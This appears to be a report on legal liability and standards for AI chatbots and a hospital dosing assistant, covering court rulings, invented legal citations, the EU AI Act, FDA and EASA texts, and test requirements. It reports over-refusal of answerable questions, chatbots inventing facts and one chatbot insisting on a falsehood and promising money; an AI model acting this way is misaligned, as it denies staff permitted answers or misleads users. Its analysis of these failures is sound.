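The best-known ruling against a company comes from Canada. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page the chatbot linked to ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

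In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but this did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers had no evidence of safeguards to weigh. He awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

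In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, ruled against a cosmetic treatment company in a judgment posted online by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Users had asked the company's chatbot whether its two managing directors, doctors with a large public following, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and in later replies gave them two specialist titles that do not exist.

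The company argued that its source texts were accurate, that an outside firm had built the chatbot, that the software worked autonomously and that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The judges rejected all four arguments. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false claims by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, which the judges took as proof that it controlled the chatbot. They added that even under a more lenient test, the company should have expected such an obvious question and taken the same precautions before launch. They also thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

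The filter suppresses the German word for a medical specialist, which makes it a crude form of refusal. The company's website had also advertised employed doctors who did hold specialist titles, so the filter may now block true answers about them.

Two weeks later the regional court LG München I (2026) issued an interim injunction against Google. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two related publishers to subscription scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. It also held that Google could have compared its summary with its source pages, as a support checker does, and had not done so even after the publishers complained. Google argued that users can follow the links and know they should, but the court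 held that this does not remove liability and that the feature would be far less useful if everyone had to check every link.

Both German rulings could still change on appeal. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and Security Management reports that Google will appeal against the Munich ruling. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the principle that a company is responsible for what its AI system tells the public. That may be right for Germany, but courts in China and the United States have been more favourable to providers.

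In the Chinese case, a user asked a chatbot about a university in June 2025, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and, as the lawyer Ivy Liang notes, neither side appealed. According to Cai, the court reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. The company was liable only if it was at fault, and the court found that it was not, given its warnings and its safeguards against hallucination. The court also found that the user had not shown any actual harm.

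In the American case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia judge dismissed the case in May 2025. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), she considered how a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have understood the reply. It mattered a lot that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could be inaccurate, according to the order quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that the journalist admitted he had not believed the claim. The judge also found no negligence.

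These outcomes conflict less than they seem to. The German claimants wanted orders to stop the false statements, which they could get without proving fault. The Chinese user and Walters wanted damages. So did Moffatt, who had relied on the chatbot and could show exactly how much money that had cost. The type of product probably mattered too. Air Canada's chatbot gave information about the airline's own fares, while ChatGPT answers questions about almost anything and tells users to check its answers.

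An assistant that answers from the hospital's own guidelines is closer to Air Canada's chatbot. An on-screen disclaimer that AI can make mistakes would probably protect the hospital very little, especially if the hospital had told staff that the assistant gives only supported answers.

The claimants also had to prove what the systems had written. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and the Munich publishers relied on emailed copies of the summaries because Google's text had since changed. A patient never sees the nurse's screen, so the hospital's own record may be the only evidence.

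### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have been stricter with lawyers, who sign their filings and have their own professional duties. In the first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it contained 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and does not think there are many cases, all things considered. But he explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track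 every fake citation in court filings. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on false material, so it omits errors that nobody noticed.

Penalties for false AI citations vary widely. One New York lawyer lost his case as a sanction and had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in another lawyer's filings, and Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that the court fined him and referred him to the state bar. Florida's court rules will now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

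An employer's safeguards may protect the employer more than the person who signs. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with quotations that did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court did not sanction the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, but it made the lawyer pay $2,500 personally. This looks fair because he had a clear chance to check, but a hospital whose reviews last 36 seconds should not escape sanction just because it has extensive training records.

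Professional accountability also has a gap. Hicks notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and often cannot afford a lawyer to check their work.

### When a refusal causes harm

All of these cases concern false statements, and it is much less clear who would be liable for a harmful refusal. A claim like Moffatt's requires an untrue, inaccurate or misleading representation, and a bare "I can't answer that" is hard to describe as one. "There is no guideline on this" would be one if a guideline existed. A partial answer might be one too. For example, an answer that gives the correct maximum daily dose of paracetamol but omits the warning about other sources of the drug is misleading, even though everything it states is true.

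A patient harmed by a refusal would probably do better to rely on the duty of care the hospital already owes her. She would argue that the hospital failed to get the right dose to her in time, and the assistant's refusal would be one part of that claim. She would still have to prove that the refusal caused the harm, which depends on what would have happened if the assistant had answered.

Without the assistant, the nurse would have phoned the pharmacist, so the refusal may have delayed her only by the minute she spent typing. The case for accountability is far stronger if the hospital cut the pharmacist's night shift because it had bought the assistant. Managers then chose to leave the nurse with nobody to ask when the assistant refused.

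Withheld drafts need to be stored, because without them nobody can measure over-refusal or correct the threshold. But they can also be evidence in a claim. In the invented 02:10 case, the record proves that the system had the right dose and that a threshold kept it from the nurse. A cautious hospital lawyer might advise against storing such drafts, which is a reason to set retention rules before the first claim arrives.

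If courts penalise false answers and nobody brings claims over refusals, suppliers and hospitals will have a legal reason to let their systems refuse too often. To counteract this, the hospital's medicines safety committee should examine harmful refusals as closely as wrong answers, and ask the person who set the refusal threshold to justify both.

### Vendor, hospital or professional

The vendor is the only party that can change the model. It sees errors across all its customers and can spread the cost of compensation among them. If it paid nothing for errors, it would have less reason to fix them. The Munich judges reasoned similarly, noting that only Google could influence its algorithms. However, the vendor of a hospital assistant may not know which guideline is in force on a ward, or that nobody answers the pharmacist's phone at night.

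The hospital does know these things, and it chooses the product, the documents, the threshold and the staffing. Moffatt and the Hamm ruling put the duty on the organisation that offered the chatbot, and the Hamm court also held the company answerable for its outside developer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability in practice for what companies' chatbots tell consumers on their websites. But two cases are weak evidence of a trend, and Moffatt was formally a negligence decision. The hospital cannot inspect the model, which is the main objection to placing the whole duty on it. A small clinic may also have little bargaining power to demand records from a large supplier.

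The argument for holding the professional accountable is that she knows the patient and is the last person who can stop a mistake. She also already answers to a regulator, which has powers that no software committee has. But the experiments on automation bias show how unreliable her check can be, and she usually has no say in how much time she gets for it.

The duty to explain does not have to fall on one party. It can follow the decisions that each could have made differently:

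| Decision | Who explains it | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| A model update that changed the confidence scores | The vendor | The hospital, under the contract |
| The threshold, the documents and the night staffing | The chief pharmacist and her managers | The safety committee and the board |
| Giving a dose after seeing the answer and its source | The nurse | Her employer and her regulator |

If the duty is split, each party can blame the others while the patient waits. A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to DLA Piper. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and each side's share of the fault. For patients, the simplest arrangement is for the hospital to answer to them first and then recover what it can from the vendor. To do that, the hospital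 needs a contract that gives it the model versions, the scores and notice of every update.

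## What laws and standards demand as of December 2026

A hospital with enough bargaining power can write duties for its vendor into a contract, but laws and standards determine what it gets without bargaining. Five points matter in each law or standard: whether it sets a numerical requirement, whether it requires refusal or a hand-off under uncertainty, whether it treats over-refusal as a fault, what the parties must record, and whether it is binding.

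### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that an outside body must assess before sale, such as certain medical devices. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The hospital's dosing assistant would probably qualify as a medical device, because EU device law covers most software that informs treatment decisions. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and systems that help judges research the law, but not the same research tool in a law firm. A chatbot that only explains benefit rules, as GOV.UK Chat does in Britain, would probably not be high-risk either.

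None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, extended the deadlines, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. The National Law Review gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Systems in regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

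The European Commission had wanted to link the delay to the readiness of supporting measures such as technical standards. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text set fixed delays instead. The duties will start on those dates even if the standards are unfinished. Until then, a patient harmed by a wrong dose must rely on existing device and liability law, including court rulings like those on chatbots.

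Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but sets no number. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, links the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art, so the acceptable level can rise as systems improve. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. If the vendor declares a 2% error rate and the pharmacists measure 5% on their wards, they can hold the vendor to the written figure.

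But the provider chooses the metric. Version B's vendor could declare 98% accuracy, which is true of the answers given, without mentioning the 300 refusals. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's limitations, and a hospital could argue that refusing 30% of questions is one, but Articles 12 to 15 don't mention coverage or over-refusal. The technical documentation, which regulators can inspect, must also give accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. That could reveal version B's 20% error rate for adults under 50 kg, if the vendor treats them as a group.

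The Act doesn't require a system to refuse when it is uncertain. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and says robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A check that refuses doubtful drafts would count, but a system that answered every question could also comply if its accuracy was appropriate.

Article 14 instead requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, here the hospital, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't mention time, so a hospital that gives a trained pharmacist 36 seconds per answer might satisfy the wording, though a regulator could reasonably decide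 that "support" includes enough time to check.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In the invented 02:10 case, a log that recorded the refusal but not the withheld draft might comply, even though nobody could then discover that the system had the right dose. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a claim over a medical injury can arrive years later.

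### European standards and the Spanish guide

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. One such standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management and corresponds to Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. Article 17 also requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, which would help a hospital find out who at the vendor approved a model update.

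An auditor using EN 18286 can check that the vendor has a procedure for choosing a confidence threshold and that its staff follow it, but the hospital still won't know whether the threshold is any good. A well-run vendor can sell an inaccurate product, and a presumption of compliance with Article 17 does not extend to Article 15.

The standard on accuracy, prEN 18229, is still a draft (hence the "pr"), and its parts were rearranged in 2026. Previously, one part covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covered "Accuracy and Robustness". AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, used that title in its guide to accuracy. Accuracy now has its own part, prEN 18229-4, so compliance plans written in 2025 may refer to the wrong document.

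According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the new part provides terminology, requirements and guidance, and "is not specific to any particular sector". A standard that covers both recruitment and drug-dosing software is unlikely to set a maximum error rate for either. It could still require providers to report coverage alongside accuracy for any system that can refuse to answer, which would fill the biggest gap in Article 15.

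AESIA wrote its guide for providers who need guidance before the standard is ready. The guide is not binding, and the agency plans to update it. It advises providers to choose metrics that suit the system's purpose and the risks they have identified, log the values during use, and give users an interface for checking them. It also advises them to compare their system with a trivial baseline, such as always predicting the most common class, but not to rely on that comparison alone. For a system that can refuse, refusing everything would be another useful baseline.

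One of the guide's examples is a system that sorts true complaints from false ones. The main risk is that it treats a true complaint as false. The fictional provider chooses the *area under the ROC curve*, which measures how well the system's scores rank true complaints above false ones. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The example sets no minimum value. The metric is also a poor match for the risk because it covers all possible thresholds at once. The provider could move the threshold, wrongly dismiss twice as many true complaints and still report the same figure.

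The guide comes closer than the Act to requiring a hand-off. When a provider cannot guarantee the minimum accuracy it has set, it should have a way to notify a person that their supervision is needed. But a minimum such as "at most 2% of answers wrong" applies to many answers together, so the guide may be calling for an alarm when overall performance falls, rather than a hand-off for one doubtful dose. The guide also asks providers to document uncertainty and suggests showing a certainty percentage with each output, though it notes that such scores are not always calibrated. The percentage does not replace a gate, because a nurse who sees "87% certain" still has to decide what to do.

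### US guidance on decision-support software

In the United States, federal law does not treat certain software that supports health professionals as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on it. A hospital's AI assistant may therefore avoid regulation as a device by showing its evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how it interprets this exclusion in guidance updated in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), two of the main considerations are whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgement and whether the professional can review its reasoning.

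According to the consultancy Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates*, most of the update tightens definitions and adds examples. But one change matters for a dosing assistant. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, such as "2.7 g", if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

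The guidance gives developers a strong reason to show the guideline beside the dose, since a product that doesn't show its reasoning is more likely to need FDA review. It sets no error rate, doesn't require refusal and doesn't measure over-refusal. The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so the same assistant offered to patients would not qualify.

This approach works only if the evidence on the screen supports the answer and the professional has time to read it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a genuine quotation often doesn't fully support the claim beside it. A hurried nurse could miss the mismatch, so developers who rely on the exclusion should test whether the evidence supports each claim, although the guidance doesn't set a passing score.

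### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper on medical devices that use AI to generate text or images. The agency states that the paper "does not represent draft or final guidance", although some press coverage called it draft guidance. The agency also states that the paper proposes no policy change and does not tell companies what evidence it expects from them. It left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

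The paper places each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently it acts, from giving information, to directing the user, to acting under supervision or alone. The other is the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause. The examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) show that information alone can be high-risk. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. The hospital's assistant never gives a medicine itself, but stating a maximum dose is closer to the insulin advice than to the poison ivy advice.

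The FDA would then test devices somewhat as medical boards test doctors, starting with benchmarks. Innolitics lists ten elements:

| Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation; escalating too little or too much |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation, drift during long conversations, over-refusal |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
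| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, interactions, special populations |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Users' health literacy, coercive language, automation bias |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations |
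| Performance in subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy |
| Acting as an agent | Safe planning, tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

Three of these elements cover the balance between answering and refusing. A device can fail the scope element by refusing a question it should answer, and the calibration element by sounding sure when the evidence is contested. A developer can't solve both problems by referring everyone to a doctor, because the escalation element also counts sending every patient to the emergency department as harm. This is the only text compared here that explicitly treats over-refusal as a failure, but it does not give the rate at which over-refusal becomes unacceptable.

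The agency would test the whole product as users receive it, not just the underlying language model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that models from other companies may influence a device's refusal behaviour and content policies. A vendor that changed nothing in its own software could therefore find its assistant refusing more dosing questions after the developer updates the model. The paper asks how device makers should detect such changes.

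Tests in more realistic conditions would follow the benchmarks. They range from running the device on old patient records, to a "shadow" trial in which it runs without affecting care, to a prospective clinical study, which not every device would need.

The FDA is considering comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice" instead of setting a fixed pass mark, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). This avoids choosing a universal error rate, but refusals complicate the comparison. Version B answers only the 700 of the 1,000 questions it is most confident about. If testers compared its error rate on those 700 with a pharmacist's on all 1,000, the pharmacist would look worse than she is. A fair test would compare the pharmacist alone with version B plus the people who answer the questions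 it refuses.

The FDA seems aware of this. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency notes that the unit to test may be the clinician and device together. It also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with what the patient would otherwise get, such as unaided judgement, a delayed specialist review or nothing. Comparing it with this fall-back could justify a different standard for a night ward with no pharmacist than for a day ward with one.

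The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version at one moment, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. The consultancy sells regulatory services to device makers, who would save money if testing before launch were lighter, but its argument fits what is known about model updates. Patients could be harmed before the monitoring detects a problem, which can take weeks if the hospital grades only a small sample of answers. Lenz (2026) recalls in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered this trade before but been reluctant to make it in practice.

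RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but objects that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. The Chamber fears that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to design around categories instead of risks. It is a business federation whose members would benefit from lighter rules, yet it also asks the FDA to count both kinds of escalation error, which would make it harder for a device to pass the tests by being cautious.

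Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not explain how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring. Formal policy could be months or years away. Key guidance followed the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, from 2019, only after several years, and in the meantime policy emerged from decisions on individual products.

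### Aviation and the declared operating domain

The AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through the EU's aviation safety law. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for putting the Act's requirements into aviation terms. It covers machine learning systems that assist people or work with them, but excludes generative AI for now. A chatbot that answers mechanics' questions from a maintenance manual would therefore have no route to approval under it.

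The proposal's most useful idea for other fields is the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the developer designed the system to work. For a camera system that recognises runways, the domain might specify daylight, a minimum visibility and certain kinds of runway. In its earlier concept paper, EASA asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the domain and to record data that can be used later to explain what the system did.

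A system with a declared domain should refuse any question outside it, even one that would pass a confidence threshold. If the hospital assistant's domain is adults and a list of 200 medicines, it should refuse a question about a child even when its confidence score is 0.99. This helps with questions unlike those used in calibration, where statistical guarantees fail. But software can measure visibility more easily than it can tell whether a typed question concerns a child, which is probably one reason why generative AI is hard to fit into the scheme.

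EASA's numbers come from its existing rules for aircraft, which limit the probability of a failure according to its severity. For large aeroplanes, a major failure should have an average probability of no more than 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, a hazardous one 1 in 10 million, and a catastrophic one 1 in a billion. Engineers also assess the loss of a function separately from its malfunction, so a blank airspeed display and one showing the wrong speed each have their own severity and limit. A hospital could likewise set separate limits for an AI system's refusals and its wrong doses, based on the harm each does.

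### IEC 61508 and failure rates

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety equipment that depends on electronics or software, such as the system that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It shows what a numerical requirement can look like in a general standard. It defines four *safety integrity levels* by how often the equipment may fail dangerously:

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure each time it is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often or continuously |
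|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Version B's gate is a kind of safety equipment, since it is meant to stop wrong drafts. It let through 14 out of 100, and a 14% failure probability is too high even for level 1. The middle column also applies only to equipment needed at most once a year. At 1,000 questions a week, the gate releases 14 wrong answers a week, or about 0.08 an hour. Even if only one wrong answer in 1,000 were dangerous, the rate would be about eight times the upper limit for level 1. These levels make more sense for a simple guard, such as a program that blocks excessive doses.

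The levels count only dangerous failures. If the reactor's safety system shuts the plant down for no reason, engineers call it a spurious trip, and the operator loses a day's production. IEC 61508 sets no limit on such trips. One of its measures, the *safe failure fraction*, improves if a device has more safe failures while its dangerous ones stay the same. That makes sense when shutting down is safe, but the same measure would give a hospital assistant credit for refusing too often.

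The standard's numerical calculations mainly cover random hardware failures. For software, it prescribes development and testing techniques that become stricter at each level, and it does not require anyone to prove the failure rate of complex software by testing. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

### Can a general standard set numbers?

The objection to setting numerical error limits in general standards is that the right limit depends on the use. A single limit would be too strict for questions about a pharmacy's opening hours or too lax for questions about dangerous drugs. A system could also meet any such limit by refusing to answer more questions.

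An accuracy score also means little without the details of the test behind it. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) had four AI agents search the medical literature and answer 65 questions from recent Cochrane reviews, which are careful summaries of the evidence on a treatment. When the agents could find the review itself, their average scores were 0.839 to 0.895 out of 1. When he hid the reviews and limited the search to earlier publications, scores fell to 0.320 to 0.570. Replacing the AI judge that graded the answers also changed the agents' ranking, even though the two judges agreed on 94% of grading decisions in the easier condition. A regulator who required "a score of at least 0.8" would first have to specify the questions, the sources the agents may search and the judge.

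The scoring rule also contains policy choices. Gumus deducts 6 points for an invented source, 3 for overstating the evidence and 2 for refusing a harmless question. An answer that would otherwise earn all 12 points but includes one invented source gets (12 − 6)/12 = 0.5. A bare refusal gets 0 with or without the 2-point deduction, because scores can't go below zero. An agent that invents a source can therefore outscore one that declines to answer. That ranking is wrong for a system that must give only supported answers, though it may be reasonable for a benchmark of research skills. The rubrics are still Gumus's drafts, and physicians are reviewing them.

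The counterargument is that an audit against a standard without numbers can show that a vendor has a testing procedure, a signed risk analysis and a complete archive, but not whether one dose in 50 is wrong or one in five. If "appropriate" has no agreed meaning, each provider judges its own product. Lenz makes a related criticism of the FDA's paper. Companies should derive their pass marks from what they designed the device to do, but the paper does not discuss how to set those design goals for a device whose outputs vary. She thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk.

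A general standard can include numbers even though, as the objection says, no single error rate suits every use. IEC 61508 covers many industries and has a numerical scale, and engineers decide which level a particular reactor needs by analysing the hazards. An AI standard could similarly define levels for the error rate among answers and for severe errors, require providers to report coverage with them, and specify how many test answers each level needs. Hospitals and medical regulators would then choose the level for drug doses, and courts and the legal profession would choose one for legal research.

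The analogy has limits, because IEC 61508 itself resorts to prescribed techniques for software. Procedures are also worth checking when an error, such as a very rare overdose, is too infrequent to measure by testing. But a hospital can afford a test that measures an error rate of 1% or 2%, and for errors that common, a certificate about procedures is a poor substitute for measurement.

Until a standard of this kind exists, the buyer has to set the numerical requirements. The legally binding texts below set no error rate, and the one with a numerical scale binds a vendor only if a law or contract requires it.

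| Text | Sets a number? | Requires refusal or hand-off? | Counts over-refusal? | What must be recorded | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 to 15 | No; "appropriate" accuracy, which the provider declares | No; fail-safe plans are optional, human oversight is required | No | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | In force, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
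| EN 18286:2026 | No | No | No | Quality-management procedures and evidence that staff follow them | Voluntary; gives a presumption of compliance |
| prEN 18229-4 | Unlikely, because it covers all sectors | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | No; draft |
| AESIA guide | No; the provider chooses metrics and minimums | A person must be alerted if minimum accuracy cannot be guaranteed | No | Metrics over time, uncertainty, reasons for choices | No |
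| FDA decision-support guidance | No | No; the professional must be able to review the basis | No | No logging duty | No, but the law it interprets is |
| FDA discussion paper | No; may compare devices with clinicians | Would test escalation and deferral | Yes | Possible benchmark results and samples from real use | No; not even draft guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Not for accuracy; other aviation rules limit failures | Limits use to a declared domain | Not as such; loss of a function counts as a failure in aircraft safety assessments | Evidence from development and data from operation | No; proposal |
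| IEC 61508 | Yes; four levels of dangerous failure | Requires a safe response to specified hazards | No | Safety requirements, tests and assessments | Only where a law or contract requires it |

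## Writing and testing the requirements: a worked example

No law sets a maximum error rate for the vendor's product, so the hospital has to set its own. Suppose the first draft of the requirement reads "the assistant must be accurate". A vendor could claim that a product that is right 80% of the time meets it, and nobody could prove the vendor wrong.

The pharmacists can fix the sentence in four steps. They replace "accurate" with a 2% limit on the error rate among answers. They specify that the error rate is measured on a random sample of the questions ward staff ask about adults. A lucky sample can make a poor system look good, so they add a confidence level of 95%. Finally, they name the chief pharmacist as the owner, who has to explain any failure to the medicines safety committee. The requirement becomes "The chief pharmacist must show, with 95% confidence, that at most 2% of the assistant's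 answers to ward staff's questions about adults are wrong." This is clumsier than the first draft, but the pharmacists can test whether the assistant meets it.

### Nine requirements

The table gives a full set of requirements for the invented hospital. The limits are illustrative, and each must hold with 95% confidence. A question is *answerable* if it and the approved documents together contain enough information to answer it correctly. The pharmacists decide which questions are answerable before they see any replies.

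| Requirement | Limit | Questions | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | At most 1 in 1,000 answers | Random sample from the wards | Chief pharmacist |
| Wrong answers | At most 2% of answers | Random sample | Chief pharmacist |
| Unsupported claims | At most 3% of answers contain one | Random sample | Vendor's head of product |
| Coverage | At least 70% answered | Answerable questions in the sample | Vendor's head of product |
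| Over-refusal | At most 15% refused despite a correct, supported draft | Answerable questions in the sample | Chief pharmacist |
| Hand-off | At least 90% get a reply within 15 minutes, by day and by night | Refused questions | Pharmacy manager |
| Repeatability | At least 90% get the same outcome in five identical attempts | 200 questions from the sample | Vendor's head of product |
| Patient groups | At most 4% of answers wrong in each named group | Extra questions for each group | Chief pharmacist |
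| Records | At least 99% of exchanges fully recorded | Random exchanges | Head of clinical IT |

Coverage and over-refusal have different causes. If the search misses a passage and the gate rightly withholds a bad draft, coverage falls but over-refusal does not rise. Over-refusal rises when the gate withholds good drafts. The chief pharmacist is responsible for the over-refusal limit because they set the gate's threshold.

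"Severe" also needs a definition that graders can apply. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. The paper's four-level safety scale rates answers regardless of how cautious they sound. An answer gets the worst rating, "dangerous", if following it at face value would harm the patient. The hospital could use the same test for a severe error.

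### The test questions

Error rates and coverage have to be measured on the random sample, because it reflects what nurses ask. Random questions rarely include a withdrawn guideline or a confused conversation, so the pharmacists also write eight challenge sets and report those results separately.

| Set | How the pharmacists make it | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Include every detail the guideline needs | Answer and show the source |
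| Unanswerable | Remove the patient's weight, or delete the passage from a test copy of the documents | Ask for the weight, or hand off |
| Out of scope | Ask about a child or an unlisted medicine | Hand off, however high the confidence score |
| Outdated source | Put a withdrawn guideline beside the current one | Use the current one |
| Conflicting sources | Include two current documents with different limits and no agreed ranking | Present both limits, or hand off |
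| Urgent | Describe a suspected overdose or another emergency | Immediately show the approved emergency answer, or the passages and a phone number |
| Paraphrases | Add abbreviations and typing errors; in some questions, change the weight | Change the dose only if the facts have changed |
| Long conversations | Switch to a second patient after twenty messages | Use the second patient's details |

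The first two sets work best as pairs. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) describes a medical benchmark that removes key context from questions to see whether models abstain. If the pharmacists test each question with and without a key detail, and count a pair as passed only when both replies are right, an assistant can't pass by refusing every question about a difficult drug.

Guidelines conflict often enough to supply real examples. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) cites two 2023 guidelines that contradict each other on giving empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, to patients with moderately reduced kidney function. According to *ARCagent* (2026), ordinary retrieval systems return the most relevant passage without indicating that another source contradicts it. ARCagent's design uses a register of known conflicts. A hospital could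 keep one too and draw test questions from it.

The test should use the exact product that nurses will use. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared models on 200 radiology questions, with clean evidence, conflicting evidence and various search methods. The set-up explained more of the variation in safety than the model family did. Serious errors were concentrated in a few questions, so when the pharmacists find a question that causes one, they should write more like it.

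Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence, for each challenge set, that the assistant behaves wrongly on at most 5% of such questions. It could ask 59 questions and allow no failures, but an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass only 55% of the time. Asking 124 questions and allowing up to two failures gives the same confidence, and that assistant would pass about 87% of the time.

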